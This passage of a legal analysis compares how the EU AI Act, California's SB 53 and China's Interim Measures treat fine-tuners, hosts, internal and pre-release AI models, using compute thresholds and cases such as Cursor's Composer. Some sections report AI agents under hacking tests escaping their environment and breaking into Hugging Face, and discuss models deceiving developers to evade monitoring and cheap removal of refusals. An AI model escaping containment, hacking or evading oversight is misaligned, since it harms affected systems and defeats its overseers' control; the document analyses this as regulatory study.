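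Clearview is an imperfect comparison because it had stopped looking for customers in Europe, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba still want them. These companies sell subscriptions and API access, and their licences that charge large businesses depend on those businesses taking legal terms seriously. A German bank's lawyers will ask whether a supplier complies with the AI Act, and a published order against Moonshot would show that Moonshot does not. DeepSeek's commitments in Italy and its changes in South Korea show that a Chinese developer will do some of what a foreign regulator asks to keep access to a market.

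The reply is convincing for duties that take little effort, such as writing a copyright policy, summarizing training data or appointing a representative. It is much weaker for the more burdensome ones. Nothing in DeepSeek's record suggests that it would delay a model for months of risk assessment because the EU required it, and an order that comes after an open-weight model is released is useless. So the EU rules reach Chinese developers with large businesses in Europe in practice as well as in law, but they reach the start-ups in practice only as far as those companies want European money. A developer that only publishes weights and earns nothing from them is, for now, covered in law but not in practice.

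If Kimi K3 was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the EU AI Act required Moonshot to notify the European Commission. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If K3 appears on that list, either Moonshot notified the Commission or the Commission designated the model without a notification.

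## When does hosting or fine-tuning another company's model make a company responsible for it?

Hosting another company's model does not normally make a company its provider under the EU AI Act, and it probably brings no duties under California's SB 53 either. In China, a company that offers the model to the public as a service is a provider, whoever trained it. A company that fine-tunes a model generally becomes responsible for it in the EU if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. In California, whether fine-tuning makes a company responsible depends on an ambiguous clause that no court seems to have interpreted. China has no compute test, so fine-tuning there mainly affects which filing the company needs.

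### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act mentions in a recital that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but it does not specify when that happens. The European Commission addressed this in its 2025 guidelines, drawing on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the guidelines, a company that alters another company's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the resulting model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

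Under the Commission's test for "significantly", a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 1.1 × 10^24. That is roughly 760,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand customer emails uses a tiny fraction of that much compute.

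The threshold is set as a share of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of text takes more operations for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number of operations would cover companies because they chose a large base model, even if they changed it very little. One-third of the compute means training on about a third as much text as the original developer used, or nearly 5 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

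The Commission thought in July 2025 that few modifications would meet the criterion and called it mainly forward-looking. The figure is only indicative. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later answers from the Commission, under which responsibility may depend on both how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the result. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new guidance on general-purpose models among the developments of mid-2026, so a company near the threshold has reason to check the current text.

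A few details can decide a close case:

- If the original model does not have systemic risk, the comparison covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task before each update. It is unclear how much of that generation counts.
- A company may modify the same model several times. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether two steps of 20% add up to 40%. Their emphasis on a model's whole life cycle suggests that they might.
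- Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission treats control over the weights as a possibly important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the developer might be responsible for changes its customers requested.

### When nobody has published the original figure

Many developers do not publish their training compute, and the Act does little to help a modifier learn it. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the technical file that a provider keeps for the authorities includes computational resources, but the FAQ doesn't mention them when it describes the documentation for companies that build on the model.

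If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses one of its general thresholds instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These substitutes can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and its developer didn't publish the figure. The ordinary rule would set the limit at about 1.7 × 10^24, fifty times the substitute. A company that used 10^23 operations to modify the model would count as a provider only because the figure was unpublished. Companies that modify models therefore have a reason to choose ones with published training compute.

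A modifier doesn't always need an exact estimate of the compute used to train the original model. If it plans to add 10^24 operations, it only has to show that the original took more than 3 × 10^24. For an open-weight model, it can count the parameters and make a cautious guess about the amount of training text.

### What the new provider must document

The modifier has to document only what it changed and which new data it used, and it adds this to any existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data likewise cover only the data it used itself. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative.

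If the modified model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because a dangerous capability may come from the original and new training combined. If the original model already had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

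A company that modifies a model can't rely on the original developer's open-source status. If it takes a model under the permissive MIT licence, trains it heavily and sells the result as a closed product, that product is not released under an open licence. The company therefore has to meet the documentation duties, even if the original developer is exempt.

The original developer is still the provider of the original model if it placed that model on the EU market. Further training by an unrelated company doesn't count towards that model's compute total, because the Commission treats further development as part of the same model only when it is done by the provider or on its behalf.

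### Repositories and cloud hosts in the EU

Hugging Face is not the provider of the models on its site because it only stores files that other organisations have made and put their own names on.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon when it sells access to a Chinese model on its Bedrock service. The Commission lists cloud services as one way a model can reach the market, but Amazon didn't develop the model. If a bank in Frankfurt can use Moonshot's Kimi through Bedrock, Moonshot is the provider. Selling the model under a new name would not clearly make Amazon the provider. Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system becomes responsible for it, but Chapter V has no equivalent rule for models.

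If a host also builds a product with the model, such as a chatbot for job applicants that uses Moonshot's Kimi, it may be the provider of that AI system and have the duties that apply to such systems. Moonshot would still be responsible for the model.

### When the original developer has excluded the EU

When a model enters the EU only inside someone else's product, its original developer is normally still the provider. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the company that integrated the model into the product is the provider instead, even if it didn't alter the model.

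Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large may exclude the EU clearly enough to shift responsibility to companies that use the model there. If a start-up in Lisbon breaks the licence by building a customer-service app on Hunyuan-Large and selling it in Portugal, the start-up may count as the provider of a general-purpose model that took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. It couldn't use the lighter documentation rules for companies that modify a model, because it hasn't modified anything. It would apparently need a full technical file and a summary of training data that only Tencent has. It probably wouldn't get the extra time to comply allowed for models placed on the EU market before August 2025 either, since on this view Tencent never placed the model on that market.

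The result is harsh on integrators, though they can protect themselves by reading the licence. The alternative would leave a model in use in the EU with no provider. Developers can easily pass on responsibility, since a paragraph in a licence is enough, but those that do so give up lawful European customers.

The guidelines do not address a cloud host that offers a bare API in the EU for a model whose developer has excluded its use there. The host didn't develop the model and may not have integrated it into a system. The Commission could argue that an API service is a system, but that would stretch the term.

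### California: whose compute counts?

SB 53 has no one-third rule. Two parts of its definitions, which AGORA reproduces, point in different directions when one company continues another's training.

Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). Under subdivision (i)(2), the total must include compute for the original training run and for later training and other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

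**Only the company's own compute counts.** This reading takes the words "the person has used" literally. A company that adds 10^25 operations to someone else's model has used 10^25, a tenth of the threshold, and would not be a frontier developer. Subdivision (i)(2) would only stop a developer from splitting its own work into stages, each below 10^26. This fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

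**The original training run counts even if another company performed it.** Subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in subdivision (i), which expressly include the original run. The text refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that it be the developer's own. The words "the developer applies" describe the later modifications and don't clearly limit who performed the original run. A company that materially changes a model above 10^26 operations by fine-tuning it would therefore be a frontier developer, however little computing power it added.

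The own-compute reading, which counts only the compute a company used itself, seems better. If the total counted regardless of who used the compute, the legislature could have ended the sentence after "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". But the rest of the sentence still has some purpose on the total-compute reading, because it explains how to treat a run that has only begun. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally, which favors the total-compute reading.

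The consequences also favour the own-compute reading, because the total-compute reading leads to results the legislature is unlikely to have wanted. A graduate student who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model and shared the result might have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state. Curl warned that the same reading could make Airbnb a large frontier developer because of a customer-service bot.

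But under the own-compute reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. Two subsidiaries of the same group might split training this way to avoid the rules, because SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A court might refuse to accept an arrangement designed for that purpose.

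The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law describes the threshold as covering cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications, and Orrick's summary is similar. Both are correct for a developer that modifies its own model, but neither addresses a model that one company trains and another modifies.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had an explicit test for fine-tuned models. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The legislature may have left this test out of SB 53 because it no longer wanted to cover companies that fine-tune other people's models, or because the drafters thought the cumulative clause served the same purpose. The Department of Technology could recommend clearer wording in its yearly review.

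A related complaint, made in the Substack essay *More on SB 53*, is that the law appears to hold the original developer responsible for other people's changes to its model. The essay proposes adding a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new obligations for the original developer. The complaint looks weak for open weights, because the enacted text requires a developer to publish a report before deploying a model, and Meta does not deploy a version that somebody else has trained and released. It is stronger for fine-tuning through an API, where the original developer runs the customer's modified version on its own servers.

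### Hosting under SB 53

Under SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A cloud service that sells access to Claude therefore deploys it. But only frontier developers have to publish transparency reports, and a company that hosts models without training any is not a frontier developer.

The law is less clear about a host that also trains frontier models. The reporting duty applies to a frontier developer that deploys "a new frontier model", without specifying that the model must be its own. If Amazon has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the literal text could require it to publish a report on each new Claude model it adds to Bedrock, even though Anthropic has already published one. A court would probably reject this reading, because other provisions, including the one on incidents, refer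 to the developer's own models, and a model that Anthropic has already released is arguably no longer new.

### China: whoever offers the service

The Interim Measures make a company responsible for the service it offers. A company that runs an open-weight model and sells access to the mainland public is a provider, even if it offers only an API. Chinese cloud companies such as Huawei and SiliconFlow began offering DeepSeek's models in February 2025. Each was responsible for its own service, and DeepSeek was responsible for the one it ran. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, Amazon would not become a provider by selling the same models in Frankfurt.

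Two companies can also both be responsible as providers for the same answer. If a travel company in Chengdu puts Alibaba's Qwen into its app through an API, Alibaba provides the API, the travel company provides the app, and each is responsible for what its own service produces. The travel company is therefore responsible for its app's answers even though Qwen generates them. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it and correct the problem through measures such as further training. The travel company can filter answers or switch the feature off, but it would need Alibaba to retrain the model.

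The lighter local registration is for companies in this position, because the regulator already tested the model when its developer filed it. It shortens the procedure but doesn't reduce the company's responsibility for what the app produces.

The lighter route becomes doubtful once a company changes the model. Fine-tuning can undo the behaviour that the regulator tested, so a company that trains a filed model further and offers the result to the public will probably have to make its own filing. A company that runs an unmodified copy of a filed model on its own servers has a stronger but still uncertain claim to the lighter route. The regulator tested that model, but the filing was for a service with its own filters.

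Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources. The February 2024 technical document, since replaced, also called for the base model to be filed. The registration route is open only to applications built on filed models, so a company that wants to build on OpenAI's gpt-oss has to take a slower and less certain route than one that builds on Qwen.

### Two examples

Suppose one company downloads an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, adds 5 × 10^24 of its own, and sells the result in Germany, California and mainland China. A second company starts from a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^25.

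| | 6 × 10^24, plus 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26, plus 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute as a share of the original | 83% | 5% |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| EU: is the modifier a provider? | Yes | No, if it knows or can estimate the original figure |
| EU: does the modifier have systemic-risk duties? | Presumably yes | No, if it is not a provider |
| California, counting only its own compute | Not covered | Not covered |
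| California, counting the original run | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| China | Provider of its service | Provider of its service |

The first company's limit in the EU is 2 × 10^24, and it used two and a half times that. The original model was below the systemic-risk threshold, so the automatic presumption for modified systemic-risk models doesn't apply. But a provider that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and Article 51 presumes that a model above 10^25 has systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. With the permitted 30% error, the true total could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

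In California, the first company is below the threshold on either reading, because it reaches only 11% of it even when the original training run is counted.

The second company would have to add about 6.7 × 10^25 operations to reach a third of the original model's training compute. At 10^25 it is well short of that, so the original developer is still the only provider in the EU. But if the company can't establish roughly how large the original run was, a substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24 applies. Its 10^25 operations exceed that limit, which makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk. It could avoid this by showing that the original took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

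In California, the second company is a frontier developer only if the computing power used in the original training run counts toward its total. If it does, and the company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, the company would also have to publish a safety framework and could face penalties. SB 1047's explicit test for fine-tuning would have excluded the company, because it used 10^25 operations and the threshold was 3 × 10^25.

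Neither calculation matters under China's rules. Both companies have changed the model they started from, so both would probably need a full filing if their services can influence public opinion.

A modified model may cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold without any company being responsible for it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, so the one-third limit for a modifier is about 2.6 × 10^24. A company that added 2.3 × 10^24 would stay under that limit but bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. Alibaba wouldn't be responsible for the new version, and on the indicative test the modifier wouldn't be either. The Commission could respond that moving a model across the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines allow this reading but don't discuss it.

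### DeepSeek's R1 on American servers

Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers in early 2025. In the EU, DeepSeek is responsible for the model and has until August 2027 to comply, because R1 predates the rules. In California, nobody has duties for R1 itself, because its training used a total of about 4 × 10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 threshold. Microsoft and Amazon would be providers under China's rules only if they offered R1 to the mainland public.

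In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained on some 40,000 prompts to answer questions about subjects censored in China. If each example ran to 2,000 tokens, one pass over the data would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. The one-third limit for R1 is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, tens of thousands of times higher. Perplexity is therefore not a new provider under the indicative test, even though it noticeably changed the model's behaviour.

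The main weakness of the one-third rule is that someone can make a model dangerous without using much compute. Removing a model's refusals takes very little, and a similar method could remove its refusal to help with weapons. The legal test refers to a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission could treat whoever makes such a modification as a new provider. A modifier who relied on the published figure would have reason to complain, and one who released the model anonymously would be hard to find.

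Most commercial uses raise no such difficulty. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support, according to an investigation by two US House committees. If Airbnb does this in Europe without heavily retraining Qwen, Alibaba is responsible for the model and Airbnb for the support system. To become the provider of a modified Qwen2.5 72B, Airbnb would have to spend about $3.6 million on chips, which would be a lot for a customer support system.

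### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, a coding-software company in San Francisco, is the clearest case of a Western company passing the one-third limit. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a base, continued pretraining it on a large dataset of mostly code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training was therefore about three times the original, or nine times the EU's limit. Some of it may not count, because reinforcement learning involves so much generation. But even if only an eighth of it counted, Cursor would still be above a third. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its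 own share at 85%, which is more than five times the base.

The total compute for both Composer versions is probably also above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, so K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Composer 2's total is about 2.4 × 10^25. Composer 2.5's total is about 4 × 10^25. Even if K2.5 took only as much compute as the original K2, 3 × 10^24 operations, both Composer versions would be above the threshold. The percentages come from Cursor, which may not count operations as the Commission does, but the margin is fairly wide.

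Composer looks like a general-purpose model under the EU rules, though Cursor could argue otherwise because it describes Composer as specialised for software engineering. The Commission treats code as text, its examples of narrow models are for tasks like transcription, and Composer inherits general abilities from Kimi K2.5. Cursor also reports that people use Composer to answer questions and write plans. If the Commission considers it general-purpose, Cursor is the provider of a model with systemic risk wherever it sells Composer in the EU, and Moonshot is responsible only for K2.5. Cursor should then have notified the Commission, but nothing public shows whether it did.

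Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Moonshot that Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform for training and running models, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Supplying the platform doesn't make Fireworks a provider. Even if its staff had done some of the training for Cursor, the Act would treat Cursor as the company that had the model developed.

SB 53 doesn't reach Composer 2.5 on either reading, because about 4 × 10^25 operations is less than half the threshold. It may reach the next model. Cursor says it is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, as xAI is now also called, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model will take between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. Because it is being trained from scratch, there will be no dispute over whether to count another developer's original run. Cursor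 will also meet the revenue test, because SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and the whole group's revenue counts. The product has since been renamed Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Under China's rules, Cursor would be a provider if it let programmers on the mainland use Composer. It could argue that a coding tool has little power to shape public opinion and therefore needs no filing. Moonshot's filing for its own service wouldn't cover Composer, because Cursor retrained the model so heavily.

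Cursor did not confirm that Composer 2 was built on Kimi until users had found references to it, according to eWeek. The EU's rules might not have made this public sooner, because the technical file goes to the AI Office on request and the public summary of training data covers only what the modifier added. The Trump administration is reportedly considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Cursor has told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out its use of these models.

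## Do the rules cover models that are used internally or not yet released?

California's SB 53 covers a large model that its developer uses only inside the company, and it covers the developer from the day training starts. In the EU, a developer has duties before release if it intends to put the model on the European market, but lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover a model that never leaves the company. China's Interim Measures don't apply to a model that the mainland public can't use.

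Developers often use a model for months before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The paper also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Internal versions can also carry different risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often use versions that comply with any request. Developers may also let these versions change code or start training runs, which an ordinary customer's chatbot can't do.

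### California

Section 22757.12 of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must then follow its framework, so if OpenAI promised a review before its engineers started relying on a new model and skipped it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

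The act doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper consider this a critical ambiguity, because the word could refer to the length of use, the number of tasks or how far the company relies on the results. The gap seems narrower than they suggest, since the word appears only in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to report on it to the state have no such qualifier. A model that ten researchers use for a week is in internal use, even if the use is not extensive.

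Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. A developer could propose every six months, and the act doesn't require the Office to approve the schedule, though Kwon and Casper call the summaries quarterly. The Office receives only the summaries, not the test results behind them, and must restrict access to staff who need to know.

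Kwon and Casper give an example of what this can miss. A company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable. The company decides which changes are large enough to need new disclosures, so it can treat each small step as immaterial. The state would learn of the combined effect only from a later summary, and only if the company had reassessed the model by then.

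Incident reports also cover internal models. The Office's reporting form must record whether the incident was associated with internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, although outsiders are unlikely to know about one that stayed inside a company.

The public learns much less about models used internally. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so it can use one internally for years without publishing anything specific to that model. Its framework would describe in general how it handles risk from internal use, and the summaries it sends to the state are confidential.

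SB 53 applies even before a developer uses a model internally. A person becomes a frontier developer by starting to train a large enough model, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing or storing a model. The law therefore covers a finished model that is stored but not used.

A half-trained model is harder to classify, because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a start-up has used 6 × 10^25 of the 2 × 10^26 operations planned for its first large training run. It is already a frontier developer, but it could argue that it has no frontier model yet and so can't have had a reportable incident with one. A court might reject this argument, because it would mean that the start-up's duties began before it had a model to which most of them could apply.

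### The EU: the argument from market placement

The argument that the AI Act leaves out internal models starts with Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The absence of that phrase for models suggests that a company's own use of a model isn't enough to bring the company under the Act.

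Two other provisions support this reading. Article 3(63) removes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On this reading, a laboratory that never supplies its model to anyone in Europe has no duties under Chapter V, even if it uses the model extensively in its own operations.

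### The EU: the argument from recital 97

The opposing argument relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A provider can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use. On this reading, a developer that connects an unreleased model to its code base and gives the resulting tool to engineers in Dublin has placed the model on the EU market.

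Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than reading "placing on the market" to include supply to a company's own staff, which he admits strains the natural meaning of the words. A bare model can do little inside a company, and once it has tools, permissions and an interface, it is part of a system. Kwon and Casper also accept this argument and expect it to cover most internal models in real use.

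The recital also contains an exception, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes. The duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. This supports the view that the rules can cover internal use, because the exception would otherwise be pointless.

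The exception may not be available for the most capable models. According to the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the European Commission treats this as a further condition, so a developer can't use the exception for a model with systemic risk. The Commission didn't repeat the condition in its guidelines of July 2025. The only uses it lists there as outside the exception are internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

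Even the narrower wording could cover the leading laboratories. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If Anthropic's engineers used an unreleased model to write the software behind its European products, the Commission could call that process essential to a service for third parties. Anthropic could reply that its engineers could write the code without that model. If Anthropic used the model only to sort invoices, it would more easily qualify for the exception, unless the model had systemic risk.

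*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) argues that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes only work done before internal use begins. On that reading, training and testing the model would be exempt, but giving it to staff as a working tool would not. The Act's separate exemption for scientific research is unlikely to cover a tool that helps build commercial products.

The case for coverage is vulnerable because it depends on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital can't create a rule that the articles lack. The argument works if recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, but if the recital extends the term to a model that nobody outside the company has received, a developer could fairly object that Article 2(1)(a) doesn't go that far.

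Pistillo also argues that, given the Act's purpose, it would be odd to cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the strongest ones. This would be less odd if the Act still covered systems built on the strongest models and only the duties attached to the models did not apply. But few internal coding tools would count as high-risk systems, so the rules for systems would then require little of the company.

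The argument also depends on where the system is used. A system that only employees in San Francisco use is not for "own use in the Union", and the Act's rule on output used in the EU doesn't cover models. A developer that wanted to avoid Chapter V could therefore keep an internal model away from its European offices, although it would still have to consider whether the model is essential to anything it sells in Europe.

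### Models on their way to release

Pistillo warns against confusing internal use with the period before a developer releases a model that the Act will cover. The case for duties is stronger in that period, because the requirement to notify the Commission of a planned training run above 10^25 operations would make little sense if Article 2(8) removed every duty before release.

The Commission said in its 2024 questions and answers that many duties concern the research phase of models "intended for but prior to" market placement. Article 55, for example, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development. In the guidelines, the Commission treats the large pre-training run, not any smaller experimental run before it, as the start of a model's life, and expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously from then on.

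The Commission had promised to explain how this fits with Article 2(8), but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines. The omission matters for a developer that hasn't decided where to sell. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations for a model it may or may not offer in the EU. If it notifies nobody and then releases the model there a year later, it can't go back and assess the risks of training as they arose. A company that has released all its earlier models in the EU would struggle to claim that it was undecided, though the claim would be more credible from one that usually stays out.

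The Commission counts all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI further trains a model that is already on the EU market and keeps the new version in-house, that version also counts as on the market. On this view, only a model from a new pre-training run can be unreleased, so a developer that builds several generations on one run would have little room to rely on Article 2(8).

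The Code's safety chapter also suggests that internal use is covered for companies that signed it. According to Pistillo, signatories commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life and to continuing its development or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also consider whether a model can automate AI research and describe how they use it to develop other models. But the Code is voluntary and applies to models that the Act already covers, so it can't settle the dispute about scope, though it does suggest that its drafters expected internal use to matter.

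Kwon and Casper think the AI Office would still see little of an internal model. Signatories must send detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market, so for an internal model the Office would mainly have the company's general safety framework. This fits poorly with their own reading of recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing on the market, the detailed reports should be due then too. They also worry that the provider itself judges whether a model has changed enough to need an updated report, which is true however recital 97 is read.

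A court would probably accept that a developer has duties before release if the model is intended for the EU market. It is much less certain that a court would apply the rules to a model used only by the developer's own staff, though the Commission's statements tend to support applying them if the model has systemic risk.

### China

Under Article 2 of China's Interim Measures, coverage depends on whether a company offers a service to the mainland public, regardless of what the model can do. ByteDance's reported 10-trillion-parameter model would therefore be outside the Measures during training, and would stay outside if ByteDance used it only to help its own engineers.

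The Measures leave out models without a public audience because they mainly control what the public sees, and these models can't spread forbidden content. Such models could still escape human control or help someone attack a computer network, but the Measures are not designed mainly to address those dangers.

The Measures set conditions for training data, which matter once a provider wants to offer the model as a service. A Chinese developer therefore has good reason to choose its data with the filing in mind, even though nobody checks the model while it is internal. If the developer never launches the model, the regulator may never learn what the training data contained.

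### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Soares reported at the time that the agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased.

News of the attack came days before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Soares that "Europe's response to it has been silence". The Commission has since sent OpenAI two rounds of questions, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has not ruled out a formal investigation. These steps don't settle whether the Act covered the unreleased model, because OpenAI is already a provider through its other models.

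OpenAI's best defence under the AI Act is that it was testing, which Article 2(8) excludes. The defence fails for the released model if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, since the exclusion covers only work done before that. If OpenAI built the unreleased model from the same pre-training run as a model already sold in Europe, the Commission would treat the two as one model. The defence is much stronger if the unreleased model came from a new run, although the Commission could still say that OpenAI's duty to assess risk began with that run.

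Article 2(8) ends with an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents reached a real company's systems, but OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated. The exception is therefore hard to apply to an escape, even one that caused real harm.

OpenAI's reports of incidents to the AI Office are weak evidence that it accepted that the Act applied, because OpenAI signed the Code. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. OpenAI could have reported the attack to keep that commitment while still disputing that the Act covered the test.

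The timing also makes it harder for the Commission to fine OpenAI. OpenAI's duties for models on the market were already in force in July, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. A fine for a failure that ended before then would invite a legal challenge. The Commission would have a stronger case if the failure continued after that date, as with an incomplete incident report that OpenAI never corrected.

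California's SB 53 almost certainly covered OpenAI's internal testing, but OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight", which closely describes the event. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Harm from such a risk coming true counts as a critical safety incident, so a costly break-in that stayed far below those thresholds probably wouldn't qualify.

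The attack could also have been reportable if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and this materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the company couldn't rely on the exemption just because the agents were being tested.

Under SB 53, the state can also penalise a large developer for not following its own framework. If OpenAI's framework promised particular safeguards for internal models and the agents escaped because the company hadn't applied them, the state could penalise it regardless of the size of the damage. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead sued under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Those laws don't depend on whether a model has been released or how much compute went into it. Governor Newsom's November proposals include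 a power to order emergency shutdowns, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

China's Interim Measures wouldn't have applied, since OpenAI offers no service to the mainland public. They also wouldn't have applied if a Chinese laboratory's agents had escaped from a similar test. Chinese law punishes hacking, but the laboratory wouldn't have broken the Measures by building or testing the model.

### Restricted release

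Developers now often let selected organisations use a model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. How the rules treat these limited releases depends mostly on who receives the model and why.

The table assumes that at least one recipient is in the EU and, for the last column, on the Chinese mainland.

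| Who gets the model | EU: placed on the market? | California: deployed? | China: offered to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Disputed | No, but the internal-use duties apply | No |
| A government institute that tests it | Probably not | No | No |
| Outside experts hired to find its flaws | Probably not | No | No |
| A few chosen companies, for their own work | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
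| Any company that applies and passes a check | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU's test of commercial supply has no minimum number of customers. If Google supplied Argon to one bank in Frankfurt and nobody else in Europe, Argon would be on the EU market from that day. Free access counts too, so the result would be the same if a developer donated the model to a hospital in Lyon that wanted to find weaknesses in its computer systems.

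The AI Act's treatment of outside testers is less certain, because the Act has no express exception for them. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, a manufacturer doesn't place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing. Lending a model to an evaluator before release looks similar. The comparison is weaker if the evaluator also uses the model for its own business.

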